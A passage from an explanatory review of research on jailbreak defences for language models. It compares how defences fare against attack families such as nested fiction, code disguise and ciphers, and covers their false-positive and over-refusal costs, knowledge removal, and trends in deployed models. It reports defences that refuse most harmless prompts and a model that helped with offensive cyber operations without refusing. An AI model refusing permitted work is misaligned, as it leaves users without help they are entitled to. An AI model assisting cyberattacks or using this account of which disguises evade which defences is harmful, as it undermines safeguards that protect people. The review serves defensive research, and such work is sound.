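Although TERM doesn't use a refusal direction, the researchers computed one afterwards and found that TERM had moved Llama's hidden states towards it during suffix attacks and away from it on harmless requests. So a defence inspired by the differences between attack families is still compatible with a shared last step. This is only mild support for one, because almost anything that makes a model refuse will probably move its hidden states towards the refusal direction.

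### Sixteen defences against nine attacks

Mia and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 harmful requests for each of nine attacks. The table gives a selection of the results. The last column is based on a separate set of 250 harmless prompts.

| Defence | Nested fiction | Disguised as code | Cipher | Average of nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
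|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 62% | 40% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 60% | 6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Erase-and-Check | 32% | 18% | 0% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| JBShield | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| SafeProbing | 2% | 4% | 0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and compares the replies, stopped most of the nested fiction attacks but hardly any of the code attacks. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains, did better against code than against fiction. Both defences work on the text of the prompt, so this difference may just reflect which disguises survive spelling changes and deletions. It doesn't show that the attacks act on different parts of the model, so it isn't enough to justify splitting jailbreaks into two kinds.

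Fourteen of the 16 defences cut the success rate of cipher attacks to zero, and TERM nearly did the same on three models. This counts against the expectation that ciphers would be harder to stop than other attacks, but it doesn't prove that they share a mechanism with those attacks. A small model may barely be able to follow a cipher, in which case almost any disturbance would break the attack.

SafeProbing, which checks for signs of harm while the model writes, had the best balance on Llama. With it, the model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than it did undefended. On Qwen3.5 4B, however, SafeProbing raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 7.6% and roughly doubled the response time. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction much like the one Kabir and Tiganj tried on their altered models, had the best overall score on Qwen, but on Llama it raised these refusals from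 8% to 22%.

### What general defences cost

A defence can stop every attack by making the model useless. In Mia and colleagues' test, two of the 16 defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, blocked every plain harmful request but also refused all 250 harmless prompts. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes defences that alter early layers and reach a 0% attack success rate, but the model then answers safe prompts with gibberish, which a count of refusals would miss.

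Measured false-positive rates vary widely. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a classifier called PromptGuard flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts. JBShield refused 87.6% of them in Mia and colleagues' test on Llama, but in *HE-Guardrail* (2026) it rejected one out of 1,805. The tests used different prompts and set-ups, and a detector's cut-off can greatly change its results, so a single figure for a defence is of little use without those details.

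The system in *GuardrailAgent*, which screens both prompts and answers, detected every attempt by two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The older Llama Guard tested in *HE-Guardrail* rejected 1.83% of harmless prompts, or 18,300 per million. In a month-long trial, Anthropic's latest classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 per million, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%.

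Companies also knowingly accept some unnecessary refusals. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's cyber abilities, and said that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the earlier Fable 5 switched to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

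Some defences are slow. SmoothLLM increased the average response time on Qwen from 72 seconds to 825. General screening also has gaps. *HE-Guardrail* reports that even classifiers that follow a whole session are vulnerable to attacks whose harmful purpose emerges gradually over several messages.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to make a model less capable of helping with harmful tasks, so that a successful jailbreak is less useful to an attacker. For example, they can leave dangerous material, such as detailed accounts of cyberattacks, out of its training data.

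This defence doesn't depend on how a jailbreak works, because a model that never learned a technique can't easily explain it, whether the request comes in plain words, in cipher or after a weight change. For the same reason, the defence doesn't test jailbreaks. If it lowered a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, that would show that the model had become less capable, whereas a jailbreak study measures how often a model does what its developers trained it to refuse.

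The measure would make particular sense for a model that rarely refuses. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, so an attacker didn't need a jailbreak.

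### Why a working defence is weak evidence about mechanism

A defence can succeed for reasons unrelated to how attacks work. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that several attack families share a mechanism or have separate ones. A classifier that checks answers might have an 80% chance of blocking all the families if they share a mechanism and a 75% chance if they don't. Seeing the classifier succeed should then raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to only 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 52%.

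An intervention narrower than a classifier would be much better evidence of whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. Suppose researchers reverse one named internal change, by exactly the amount the attack caused, while the model keeps answering harmless requests. If this had an 80% chance of stopping all the jailbreak families when they share the mechanism, but only a 10% chance when they don't, success would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to about 89%. These numbers are invented, but success really would be more likely if the families shared the mechanism. Most defences are closer to the classifier, because their developers want them to work whatever the cause.

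A defence's failures are also hard to interpret. The steering method CAST stopped no cipher attacks, most likely because it didn't detect them. Gemma 2 9B was still vulnerable to reversed word order after fail-closed training but not after LAT. This could be because the two methods train the model differently, rather than because the attack works through a separate mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to look inside both trained models and see what the remaining successful attacks changed.

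Detectors may also be responding to an attack's unusual wording instead of the harm. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes it possible to check this by testing detectors on 850 harmful requests with and without an attack's suffix. A detector that flags only the versions with the suffix may miss attacks that are worded differently.

### From small open models to deployed ones

Most research on refusal directions has used open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Some of the findings seem to carry over to large deployed models, since harmfulness is apparently easy to read from the hidden states of at least some of them. Anthropic's probe does this for Claude with a weighted sum, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions classifiers on internal activations among the company's safeguards. However, a probe doesn't change what the model does, so these examples aren't evidence that a single direction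 controls refusal in those models.

Weak points often differ between models. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several models that are now old. On GPT-4 Turbo, human-written jailbreaks worked 2.6% of the time, less often than plain harmful requests (9.7%), while an automated rewriting attack worked 57.7% of the time. On a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, the human-written jailbreaks worked 41.2% of the time, but plain requests worked almost as often (40.0%). A study of how those jailbreaks affect the DeepSeek model would therefore mostly cover requests that it would have answered anyway.

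Safety training has also improved greatly since the models in many of the laboratory studies were trained. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques and reports that the improvement extends to longer interactions. An average refusal rate can't show whether the training fixed one weakness behind many attacks or several separate weaknesses.

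Testers who adapt their attacks to a defence usually get past it eventually, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. But jailbreaking has become more work. For some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

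The defences around a deployed model also affect which jailbreaks succeed. Suppose role-play and coded answers would each produce 100 successful jailbreaks of an unguarded model, and the company adds a classifier that catches 95% of the role-play cases but only half of the coded ones. Five role-play successes and 50 coded ones remain, so the coded share rises from half to about 91%, although the model itself has not changed. Researchers who study only the unguarded model would be wrong about the mixture of mechanisms in the deployed system, even if they explained every individual jailbreak correctly.
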